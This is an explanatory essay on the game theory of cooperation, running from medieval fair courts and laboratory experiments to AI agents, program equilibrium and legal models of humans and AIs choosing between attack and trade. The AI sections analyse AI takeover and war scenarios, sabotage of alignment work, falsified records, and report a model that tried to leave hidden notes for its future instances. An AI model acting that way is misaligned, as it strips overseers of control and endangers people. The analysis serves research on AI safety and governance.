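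This requires more patience than the original scheme and deals with only one kind of corruption. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat the next partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Both would gain, and the victim would never find out about the bribe. Milgrom and colleagues think this kind of corruption is probably the hardest to deter, and they leave the problem unsolved.

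### The dispute over the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues illustrated their model with the fairs of Champagne, where Flemish and Italian merchants met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. They wrote that merchants of the period developed their own laws without state enforcement of contracts. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reply that this was not true of Champagne. The fair-wardens who heard disputes were officials of the counts who ruled the region. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use the counts' ordinary courts, town courts and church courts. Edwards and Ogilvie write, "There were no private judges", and legal historians have found no universal merchant code.

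Edwards and Ogilvie also connect the fairs' decline to a change of ruler. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one fair and seized their goods. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

The original paper contains a partial answer. It allows that a judge might be a local official, that the local lord could appoint him and that the fairs locked up cheats they caught. But its model is mainly about merchants who had already gone home, beyond the reach of any court in Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie come close to the model here. They find no sign that the wardens used bans from the fairs to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, but suggest that debtors paid because absconding would have meant staying away from Europe's best market for ever.

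The fairs therefore do not prove that long-distance trade can do without public courts. However, the historical objection does not refute the logic of the payment step, which was one part of a system that relied heavily on coercion.

After 1260 the wardens used bans to put pressure on other enforcers. When the mayor of London declined to arrest a Florentine merchant over a debt from the fairs, the wardens threatened to exclude the merchants of London rather than those of Florence, because London's court had refused to act.

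### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing a cheat is profitable in the forest trade, but elsewhere it often leaves the punisher worse off. A merchant who joins a boycott gives up good business, and a villager who reports a thief makes an enemy. Second-order free riding means cooperating but leaving the punishing to others. If everyone does this, nobody punishes cheats and the original cooperation fails.

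Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Ostracism*, consider a group that produces more per head the more cooperating members it has, so expelling anyone hurts those who remain. One vote is enough to expel a member for a round. Members vote against anyone who defects, anyone who fails to vote against a defector, anyone who fails to vote against that non-voter, and so on. This deters free riding because the whole group shares the benefit of keeping a useful member, while anyone who should have voted to expel him is punished individually. It works for patient players if a member loses more by being excluded for a round than by cooperating for one.

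The scheme works even when members know which round is last. Everyone defects in that round, so the size of the group no longer matters and the others lose nothing by expelling a cheat. The threat of expulsion then supports cooperation in every earlier round. However, members also gain nothing by voting in the last round. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that voting has no downside for members. If it left them even slightly worse off, the threat would fail in the last round and then in every earlier one. This is less of a problem in an endless game, because a member who doesn't vote faces expulsion later.

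### Community or specialised enforcement

Most large societies leave serious punishment to specialists such as police and courts. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018) model these enforcers as players who need a reason to act. Producers choose how much to cooperate. Cooperating lowers a producer's own payoff and raises everyone else's, including the enforcers'. An enforcer can lower a producer's payoff, but doing so also lowers the enforcer's own. They then look for the arrangement that sustains the most cooperation at a given δ.

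If everyone sees what everyone else does and enforcers are effective enough, the best arrangement is for enforcers to punish a producer who cheats once, as harshly as they are willing to, after which everyone immediately resumes cooperating. The enforcers have a reason to punish because the producers stop cooperating if they don't.

If the community also punishes a cheat by suspending cooperation for a while, the official has less reason to punish, because he collects no fees during the suspension. Suppose he collects 3 a month while the forest trade lasts, δ is 0.8, and the traders will stop trading for good if he lets a cheat off. His future fees are worth 12, so he will spend up to 12 on punishing. If each breach also suspends trade for two months, his future fees after punishing are worth only 7.68, so he will spend at most that much.

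The suspension lowers the cheat's payoff by 2 a month, or 2.88 in present value, but it also reduces the official's spending on punishment by 4.32. It increases the total punishment only if each unit the official spends hurts the cheat by less than two thirds of a unit. An official whose spending does more harm than that should therefore act alone, while a less effective one needs help from the community.

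Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the best way to sustain cooperation avoids a general suspension of trade. The offender can instead repent by cooperating more than usual in the next round. If the group can exclude a single person from the benefits of cooperation, exclusion works better than repentance.

Cooperation is also less likely to break down by accident under specialised enforcement. In a community that polices itself, one trader's mistake can set off contagion. With specialised enforcement, the enforcer would have to make a mistake as well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that enforcers who punish once also outperform pure contagion under many kinds of imperfect information, if the enforcers are effective enough or the players are patient enough.

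This offers an answer to Hurwicz's question about who guards the guardians, but it is demanding for traders. They must notice that an official has let someone off and then give up a trade that still benefits them all, so the threat is not renegotiation-proof. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also largely set aside the danger that enforcers will rob the people they protect, although they see this as a similar incentive problem.

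### News that travels through neighbours

In some groups, people see and talk to only a few others, which is a case between a public record and complete anonymity. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) places players on a network where each observes only her neighbours' actions and sends messages only to them. The question is whether news of a breach can reach everyone when any player might suppress or invent it.

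Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla live along a road, with Ben in the middle. Carla hears about Ada only from Ben, so he can hide what Ada did or accuse her falsely, and Carla can't check. If the road is instead a ring with more houses, news also reaches Carla from the other direction, and no single person controls what she hears. More generally, under the usual assumption that players' payoffs can vary independently, the folk theorem holds for every game on a network if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. Renault and Tomala had shown that this condition is necessary, and Benso proves that it is sufficient for any number of players.

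In the proof, players who witness a breach pass on the offender's name and the date. Every message carries a fresh random number, which lets neighbours confirm who sent what. News moves one link per round, so players can also tell that a report of a distant breach is false if it arrives too soon. Once everyone knows the name, they punish the offender and later reward those who followed the rules.

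The protocol is slow. Its length depends on the longest loop in the network, and a ring of ten players needs 119 rounds. At a δ of 0.99, a punishment that starts 119 rounds from now has only about 30% of the weight of one that starts today. The proof also assumes that messages are free, that neighbours see each other's actions perfectly and that only one player deviates at a time. Because of the last assumption, it does not cover two neighbours who agree on the same lie.

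## Theory: when some players are machines

The folk theorems need players who have payoffs and can respond to what others do, but those players don't have to be human. Suppose Ben hands his side of the forest trade to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers build such agents to optimise, much as economists assume people do, but cannot be sure what a given agent is optimising. Ada can rely on the agent if it meets the conditions Ben had to meet, though a machine may do better or worse than he did on each one.

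### The conditions, one at a time

Grim trigger deters cheating only if a trader who cheats in March can still be recognised in April. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AI systems can copy, split, merge and vanish at will, and that what looks like a single agent is often a group of instances running on several models. A trader that cheats and returns under a new name escapes punishment unless someone connects the two names. If Ada has an even chance of doing so, the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it did when only half of all breaches came to light.

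Copies of a model can also have more to lose from cheating when they share a reputation. Suppose a thousand instances of one model trade with a thousand people, who share news and treat the instances as one player. An instance that cheats alone gains 2 and endangers a thousand trades, so it has reason to be honest at almost any δ. But instances of the same model in the same situation will probably make the same choice. If they all cheat, the gain is also a thousand times larger, and the threshold for δ returns to 1/2.

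An operator can shut an agent down or retrain it, and both possibilities affect the weight the agent puts on the future. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of still running next month, and a 60% chance of keeping its present aims if it does. If it values only what it receives while it has those aims, its δ is 0.48, which is too low for honest trade. If it instead cares about the state of the world, such as how many prime numbers people or machines find, it still values a payment that arrives after its shutdown, provided that someone spends the money on finding primes.

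Cheating by a machine may be easier or harder to detect. Operators can log what a program does, and DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, think computer systems could become much better than people at making their inner workings legible. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents may find ways to cheat that people cannot detect, and may erase or falsify their records. They cite Harry Pei's result that when members of a community can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived but can sometimes survive if they are "medium-lived".

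A fine deters only a player who has something to lose. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, the law professor Peter Salib observes that if the head of an AI company emptied his model's digital wallet, the law would treat the coins as already his. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. AI agents need computing power whatever their goals are, so a company that holds it for them gives courts something to seize. The company also has a lasting name, so trading partners can keep a record of its conduct.

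Finally, the theory assumes that players' preferences stay the same from round to round, but an operator can rewrite an agent's preferences overnight. This can make threats more credible. If Ben gave his agent a taste for punishing cheats, it would carry out threats that he would abandon. Ada could do the same with hers. Hadfield and Koh fear a race to the bottom in bargaining, where each side picks an ever tougher negotiator and deals that would benefit both fall through. They also mention an experiment in which language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although a machine's partner may be a person who treats it differently than they would treat another human.

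### Players with little memory

In the 1980s, game theorists modelled players with limited memory as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action and which state comes next for each action the partner might take. Grim trigger needs two states, one for leaving full bags and one for leaving empty ones.

Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limited memory can sustain cooperation in a game with a known last round. Suppose two machines will exchange bags exactly 12 times and do not discount the future. Backward induction starts from the temptation to cheat in month 12. But a machine needs twelve states to leave eleven full bags and then an empty one, because it has to keep track of the month. A machine with fewer states can only cheat earlier. It then gains 2 once and loses 2 in each remaining month, which never improves its total, so two grim-trigger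 machines are in equilibrium. Neyman also covered much larger machines, which can come close to full cooperation in long games.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 model of the endless game has the opposite result. His players prefer a machine with fewer states whenever it earns just as much. When two grim-trigger machines play each other, neither uses its punishing state, so each player would remove it. The remaining machine always leaves full bags, so its partner can gain by cheating. If players choose their machines once and for all, they can avoid this by opening with two months of empty bags, so that every state is needed. With the forest payoffs, this works if δ is at least about 0.62. In Rubinstein's model, however, players can also simplify their machines as the game goes on, and then steady cooperation cannot last.

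An AI agent can easily count to twelve, so Rubinstein's result seems more relevant today. Training that rewards a system only for what it does in practice may gradually weaken a punishment that the system never has to use. Machine players can also influence their own memories. In a safety test that Hadfield and Koh describe, a model from the AI company Anthropic predicted that its memory would be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

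### Programs that read each other's code

When a player is a program, its partner can read its code in advance to see how it will decide. Suppose Ada and Ben each write a program to handle a one-time exchange. Each program receives the other's source code and then leaves a full or an empty bag. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither trader would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although several theorists had studied similar games before him.

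DiGiovanni and Clifton describe Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the forest trade, both players then leave full bags and earn 3 each. If Ben submits anything else, Ada's program leaves an empty bag and he earns at most 1.

In this one-shot game, the partner's program deters cheating by responding to the plan to cheat before either bag is in place. In the repeated game, a cheat collects 5 before the partner can respond. Here nobody can collect the 5. Each trader gets 3 by cooperating or 1 by planning to cheat, so patience doesn't matter.

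But the codes must match exactly. If Ben types one extra space, both programs defect. Two traders who each wrote a sensible program without consulting the other would almost certainly end up with empty bags.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues published a more robust approach. Their program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two such programs seem to be stuck, each waiting for a fact about the other, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem gets them out. It says roughly that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. The argument has three steps:

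1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
2. The formal system can carry out step 1 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement.
3. Both programs find this proof, and both cooperate.

If the opponent always defects, the search for a proof that it cooperates fails, because a consistent system cannot prove something false. An extra space in the opponent's code no longer matters, since the proof depends on what the code does. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs that can search only proofs of limited length.

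A program could also predict the other program's choice by running it. If both programs do this, they run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution (2019) is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. Every chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, and all the programs before it copy that choice, so two such programs always cooperate. With ε at 1%, the chain takes 100 runs on average.

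With the forest payoffs, a trader cannot gain by submitting a program that always or occasionally defects as long as ε is at most one third, which means 1−ε is at least two thirds. Two thirds is also the lowest δ at which tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The thresholds match because the program copies its partner's choice in a simulated exchange, just as tit for tat copies its partner's choice from last month.

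Program equilibrium has a folk theorem too. Any feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least the minmax payoff is the outcome of some program equilibrium. One pair of programs supports (3, 3) and another supports (4.3, 1.01), so Ada and Ben still face the problem of which programs to write, even though they can read each other's code.

The players also need to know that the code they read is the code that will act. Someone has to run both programs exactly as submitted, and the theory assumes that this person is honest, much as older contract theory assumed an honest judge. Proofs may be of little use with a large neural network, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Simulation suits such a system better, because anyone with a copy can run it, but it fails if the system can tell a simulation from a real exchange. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of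 AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a network, as one way AI systems might make their commitments verifiable.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the theory to players with secrets. In their example, one country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but the inspectors who checked this would also discover its weak point. The country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war follows. A program could instead disclose the secret only to a partner whose own program will not exploit it. With commitments like these, the players can reach any efficient outcome that leaves nobody worse off than under punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that the systems of the time could not make such commitments. They present the result as an upper limit on how well rational players can cooperate.

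### Attack or trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) applies game theory to relations between people and AI systems that are roughly as capable as people but have different goals. It treats "humans" and "AIs" as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them, while an attack by AIs means stopping humans from pursuing their goals.

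| | Other attacks | Other ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attack** | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| **Ignore** | 0 | 3,000 |

The payoffs are those of the forest example multiplied by a thousand, but repetition cannot help as it did there. Each side designs its attack so that the other cannot strike back, which leaves the victim no later round in which to punish. Legal penalties would not deter the AIs either, because no penalty can make things worse for a system that already expects its owner to delete it.

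Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Without courts, each trade is the forest trade. With courts, each side gets 2 if one side breaches and 3 if both perform, so both do better by performing. An attack would end the game, and with it the chance to trade again.

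After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is the better strategy. They ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds.

That is true only if the players are extremely patient. Endless trade is worth 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a lower δ, no number of rounds is enough. In the AXRP interview, Salib says both sides face the choice every day. With daily trades and no impatience, endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if each side believes the chance of the relationship ending within a year is below about 20%. With monthly trades, that chance must be below about 0.7%.

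The model also has an odd timing rule: a player who attacks gets 5,000 in total, however much that player has already earned from trade. The rule matters most in the appendix's three-round game, where trade yields 4 a round and a successful attack yields 10. Three rounds of trade earn 12, so an attack seems pointless. But a player who kept the 8 from the first two rounds and attacked in the third would have 18. Trade would then fail in round three and, by backward induction, in the first two rounds too. Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere that their result needs a game without a fixed end. In such a game, a player who keeps past earnings faces the same choice in every round, and the condition is again that δ exceeds 0.9994.

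Even above that threshold, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to trade if the other does, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to trade. If it thinks trade and attack are equally likely, attacking is worth 3,000 on average and trading is worth half the value of endless trade. Trade is then the safer choice only if δ exceeds 0.9995.

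| δ | Expected number of rounds | Value of endless trade | Chance that the other side trades, above which trade is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9994 | 1,667 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Salib and Goldstein say that the payoffs are only illustrative, and a smaller prize for attacking would make all of these thresholds easier to meet. The thresholds depend on the ratio of the prize to the gain from one round of trade. Salib and Goldstein estimate neither amount, so the model shows that trade could keep the peace, but not that it probably would.

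### When one side is growing stronger

The payoffs in this model never change, although AI systems are improving quickly. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this problem using the bargaining model of war, which it takes from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. War destroys resources, so there is normally some division that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each expects 40% from war, and by making peace they can share the 20% that war would have destroyed.

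The bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each demands 56%, and together the demands exceed what there is to divide. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no record of earlier wars between humans and AIs.

It can also fail when both sides know the odds of winning a war exactly but those odds are about to change. Suppose humans and AIs will divide resources worth 1 in each of ten rounds. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources in every round from then on, and the winner would keep the rest. Humans would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first round, but only 0.3 from the second round on.

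- War today is worth 6.4 to humans and 1.6 to AIs over the ten rounds.
- A lasting split of 0.7 and 0.3 would give them 7 and 3, so both would prefer it.
- From the second round on, AIs could expect 0.56 a round from war, so they would no longer accept 0.3.
- Humans can therefore count on no more than 0.44 in each later round. Even if they receive everything in the first, their total is at most 4.96.

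Humans attack today because the AIs cannot commit their stronger future selves to peace, even though both sides would prefer a peace they could rely on. Goldstein cites Fearon's finding that rational players can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, but he worries that AI progress will come in jumps. Some bargains would themselves shift power. The AIs would become weaker if they agreed to an off-switch and stronger if humans let them improve themselves, so neither dispute has an obvious compromise.

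The same problem can prevent trade in the trading model. Suppose δ is 0.9998, so that endless trade is worth 15,000 to each side, and the AIs' payoff from a successful attack starts at 5,000 and grows by 0.1% a round. After about 1,100 rounds this payoff passes 15,000, and the AIs will attack. Humans can foresee this and will attack in that round too. In the round before, trading brings 3 and then a war worth 1,000, while attacking a side that is still trading brings at least 5,000, so both sides attack then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both sides attack in the first round, even though endless trade would be worth three times as much as a successful attack at that point.

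Salib accepts this argument in the AXRP interview, saying that if everyone can predict when war will come, they have reason to start it now. But he replies that people and states mostly behave as if their dealings could go on indefinitely, and that an end too remote for anyone to take into account does not harm cooperation. Uncertainty about the date also helps. If the AIs have the same small chance of gaining a decisive advantage in each round, that chance only lowers δ. Trade can then survive if the combined risk from this and every other threat to the relationship is less than 0.06% a round.

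Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to preserve the balance. The law could attach duties to AI rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how AIs use computing power. Humans could also make attacks less profitable, with an off-switch that worked only some of the time or a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. Both measures would lower the model's 5,000 payoff from attacking. The legal duties depend on courts being able to make AIs obey, and a shift in power would erode that ability.

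### Who upholds the courts?

Salib and Goldstein assume that judges and police will generally enforce whatever the law is. Under their proposal, human judges would have to order human companies to give AI systems computing time, and human officials would have to make the companies comply. They concede that neither humans nor AI systems can commit themselves not to capture or destroy the courts.

Two players would hardly need courts. If they are patient enough to refrain from attacking, with a δ above 0.9994, they could easily enforce small trades with grim trigger alone. Courts matter because the player called "humans" is really billions of people. A company that cheats an AI system out of a month's computing time keeps the gain but shares the danger with everyone else. The strongest case for contract rights therefore rests on a problem that the two-player model leaves out.

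Salib makes a similar point when his interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks whether reputation could replace contracts. He agrees that reputation does a lot in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, but thinks a complex economy of strangers also needs law. The judges still need a reason to rule for an AI against a human. One possible reason, based on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of enforcers, is that the judges themselves would lose something if the AIs stopped trading. For this to work, the AIs would have to notice unfair rulings and respond to them together, and AIs that can coordinate that well are also more dangerous.

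Salib and Goldstein argue that law would be useful even if humans and AI systems followed their underlying interests whatever it said. It would give them a focal point, a solution that stands out and that each side therefore expects the other to choose. In a stag hunt, that expectation can decide the outcome. They recommend granting AI systems rights early, while the systems are still weak. Humans could make weak systems work for them, so giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, and therefore a believable sign that humans intend to cooperate.

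The table above shows when such a signal would matter most. At a δ of 0.9999, AIs need to believe there is only a 4% chance that humans will trade, so almost any reassurance is enough. At 0.9995 they need 50%, so a law that raised their estimate from 40% to 60% would change their best choice. However, the people sending the signal have little to fear from AIs, so it is weaker evidence of what their successors will do when AIs are strong enough to threaten them.

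### What humans would have left to sell

The gains from trade also have to last. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually become better than people at every task, but argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her time as a lawyer is worth $500.

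An AI would probably be short of chips or energy rather than time, since it can copy itself to save time. Suppose an AI wants to find prime numbers and is short of chips. Using chips to control maintenance robots would leave fewer for finding primes, so it may prefer to pay people to look after its servers. But people need energy to live, unlike chips, and if the AI is short of energy instead, Salib and Goldstein accept that its incentive is to seize the power supply and let people starve.

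Filan raises two further difficulties. The wage could be too low to live on, even though comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides. Explaining a task to a human might also take an advanced AI more resources than doing the task itself. Salib agrees that both could happen and says the question needs much more research.

In the trading model, whether an AI does better by trading than by attacking depends on how much it gains from trade. If human work is worth only 0.3 a round to the AI instead of 3, its δ must exceed 0.99994 for trade to be worth more to it than a successful attack. An attack would also give the AI the land, energy and materials that people use, which may be worth far more to it than their labour. Comparative advantage can therefore keep trade going for a long time between sides already at peace, but it gives the stronger side only a weak reason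 to stay peaceful.

### Deals with AI systems

A developer could offer an AI system a deal without waiting for new laws. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives examples of possible deals, such as paying AIs for their labour or for a commitment not to sabotage work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). But the AI usually has to act first, like the first mover in Greif's example of sequential trade, and the developer can then refuse to pay.

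An AI has reason to doubt a human promise because it cannot sue, its owner can take back whatever it receives, and it may not be able to tell a real offer from a test. Generous promises can be the hardest to believe, as Salib and Goldstein show with a promise not to delete an AI that obeys. In their example, obedience then brings the AI 1,500, compared with 1,000 from fighting, while humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving it alone. Both gain, but every unit given to the AI comes out of the humans' share, so the AI has reason to expect that humans will later take it back. The deal is also fragile, because if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have too little to divide for both to prefer it.

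A developer can make its promise to pay an AI system more believable by putting the money out of its own reach before the system does the work. One way is to set up a trust, in which the developer hands money to trustees who must legally spend it as the terms direct. An AI system can't own the money, so the terms would have to name a purpose, such as buying computing time for a mathematical search, and a person with the right to enforce the trust. This arrangement suits a system that expects to be shut down but cares about what happens afterwards.

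A foundation set up to honour such deals would have a reputation to protect. Any one AI system may run for only a few months, but the foundation could deal with one system after another. If it broke its word once, later systems could refuse its offers, so it would have a reason to pay even a system that no longer exists. It could also strengthen its reputation by paying for work that turned out to be worth less than expected.

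Both schemes depend on what the AI can check. Trustees answer to ordinary courts, which makes them easier to trust than an intermediary who answers to nobody. But the AI learns about the trust, the foundation and its record from text that humans supply, and a developer who wanted to deceive it could invent all three. Developers who routinely test their systems with fake offers make their real offers less credible.

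Short deals require less trust. Suppose an AI does one task a week, worth 20 to the developer, for a payment of 10. If the developer pays weekly, refusing to pay saves 10 but loses a net gain of 10 in every later week. In an open-ended relationship, paying is therefore better if the developer's weekly δ is at least 1/2. If the developer instead pays 100 after every ten weeks of work, the same calculation requires a weekly δ of about 0.93. Weekly payment also means the AI never risks more than one week's work. A bargain that both sides complete within days does not depend on who will be stronger next year.

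Each side must be able to check that the other has performed. Writing a proof that a proof-checking program accepts is a good task for such a deal, and computing time that the AI can use at once is a good payment. A promise not to sabotage research is much harder to verify. If only one in ten acts of sabotage is detected, an AI with the forest payoffs needs a δ of at least 10/11 to keep its word, instead of 1/2.

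Short deals also give an AI little reason to forgo a large prize. In Salib and Goldstein's model, one trade is worth 3 and a successful attack is worth 5,000, so only the prospect of thousands more trades deters an attack. A developer can make this week's payment easy to verify, but the AI still has to believe that people will want to keep trading for years.

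## Laboratory experiments with people

The theory shows when Ada and Ben could keep trading honestly, but it rarely predicts whether they would. To find out what people do, economists pay volunteers, usually students, to play repeated games at computers with anonymous partners. The experimenter sets the payoffs and the discount factor δ, which nobody can do with a real cartel or treaty.

### Creating an indefinite future

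A session has to finish within an hour or two, so experimenters end each game at random. After every round, they use a die or a computer to determine whether the same two people play another. The chance of another round serves as δ if every round pays money and players want to maximise their expected earnings. When a game ends, players usually start another with a new partner. Experimenters call one complete game with one partner a match.

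Some game theorists object that nobody believes a session could last forever, and that if players are sure it will end by midnight, cooperation should unravel backwards from then. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reply that this argument requires players to think at the last moment that another round is impossible, and that there is no reason to expect them to think so. They do accept that players may have their own estimate of the chance of another round, since the server might crash. Comparing low and high continuation probabilities (δ) is therefore more reliable than testing an exact threshold such as one half.

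The method also leaves out impatience. Participants collect their money at the end of the session, so δ measures only the chance that the game continues. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about traders who must wait a month for the next bag.

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, who introduced the random stop in 1978, found that a higher chance of another round increased cooperation only modestly. When they raised that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. But each participant played a programmed opponent, in one match per treatment, and only the best player won a prize.

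Inexperience probably explains much of this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 later papers and estimated how first-round cooperation depends on the payoffs, δ and experience. With the forest payoffs, their estimates imply that 43% of people cooperate in their first one-time exchange and 58% in their first match at a δ of 0.9. By the fifteenth match, cooperation falls to 10% in one-time exchanges and rises to 75% at a δ of 0.9. The prospect of future rounds therefore affects experienced players far more than beginners.

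### The future or just a longer game?

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. After each round, one participant rolled a four-sided die in front of the others to decide whether the game continued. Nobody played more than one match with the same partner, and the pairing prevented anyone's choices from affecting their later partners through other people, which rules out the contagion described earlier. After the first three matches of each treatment, people cooperated 9% of the time in one-time games, 27% when the chance of another round (δ) was 1/2, and 37% when it was 3/4.

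Dal Bó also ran sessions with a fixed, known number of rounds, to test whether people simply cooperate more when they expect more rounds, even if no one can punish them at the end. A game with a δ of 3/4 lasts four rounds on average, so he compared it with a game of exactly four rounds.

| | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random stop, four rounds on average | 46% | 35% |
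| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 11% |

In the last round of the fixed game, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-time games. They also cooperated less in the first round, when both groups expected the same number of rounds. Backward induction was still a poor predictor, since it implies no cooperation at all in the fixed game.

Dal Bó also used two similar-looking sets of payoffs, both with T at 100 and S at 10. In the first, R was 65 and P was 35, which puts the grim trigger threshold at 0.54. In the second, R was 75 and P was 45, which puts it at 0.45. At a δ of 1/2, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and still only 19% with the second. The theory correctly predicted the direction of this change, which few participants could have worked out.

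### Necessary but not sufficient

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people much more practice. Their 266 students at New York University each played 23 to 77 matches under one of six treatments. The treatments combined a reward R of 32, 40 or 48 with a δ of 1/2 or 3/4, and all used T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12.

When R was 32 and δ was 1/2, cooperation was not an equilibrium, and participants learned to defect. The share who cooperated in the first round of a match fell from 29% in matches that began within the first ten rounds of the session to under 6% in those that began after more than 110 rounds. In the other five treatments, where cooperation was an equilibrium, the average rose only from 39% to 50%. In eight of the fifteen sessions under those treatments, people cooperated less in the last match than in the first.

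Lasting cooperation therefore seems to require an available cooperative equilibrium, but having one is far from sufficient. Most groups of these students did not reach the best equilibrium open to them, even with money at stake and dozens of attempts. Economists who study collusion often assume that firms will reach theirs.

### How many partners must be cooperative?

The grim trigger condition assumes that Ada is sure of Ben's strategy. Suppose instead that she thinks he plays grim trigger with probability x and otherwise always defects. She chooses between the same two strategies.

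If Ben plays grim trigger, Ada earns 3/(1−δ) by doing the same and 5 + δ/(1−δ) by always defecting. Grim trigger is better by (4δ−2)/(1−δ). If Ben always defects, grim trigger costs her 1, because she leaves one full bag for nothing and defects from then on. She does at least as well with grim trigger if

x × (4δ−2)/(1−δ) ≥ 1 − x, or x ≥ (1−δ)/(3δ−1).

| δ | Share of partners who must play grim trigger |
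| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | about 1/17 |

When δ is exactly 0.5, honest trade is an equilibrium, but Ada should try it only if she is certain that Ben will trade honestly too. When δ is 0.75, starting with a full bag serves her as well as starting with an empty one, even if she expects four in five partners to cheat her.

Dal Bó and Fréchette call this share the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, and use it to measure strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which equilibrium the other players expect. Cooperation is risk dominant when the share is at most one half, which means that grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. In the forest trade, this requires a δ of at least 0.6.

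With general payoffs the condition is

x ≥ (P−S) / [(P−S) + (R−P) × δ/(1−δ) − (T−R)].

This share depends on S, the payoff from being cheated, but the grim trigger threshold does not. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a treatment equivalent to the forest trade with a δ of 0.75 and an S of −15 instead of 0. Honest trade was still an equilibrium for any δ above one half, but the required share rose from 20% to 80%, and hardly anyone cooperated. John Kagel and Daniel Schley ran an experiment with the same δ and the equivalent of the ordinary forest payoffs, and just over half of the participants cooperated at the start of the seventh match.

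The measure also ranks the six treatments of the 2011 experiment almost perfectly by cooperation rate. The last two columns show how often people cooperated in the first round of a match.

| R | δ | Share required | First match | All matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 1/2 | no share is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
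| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

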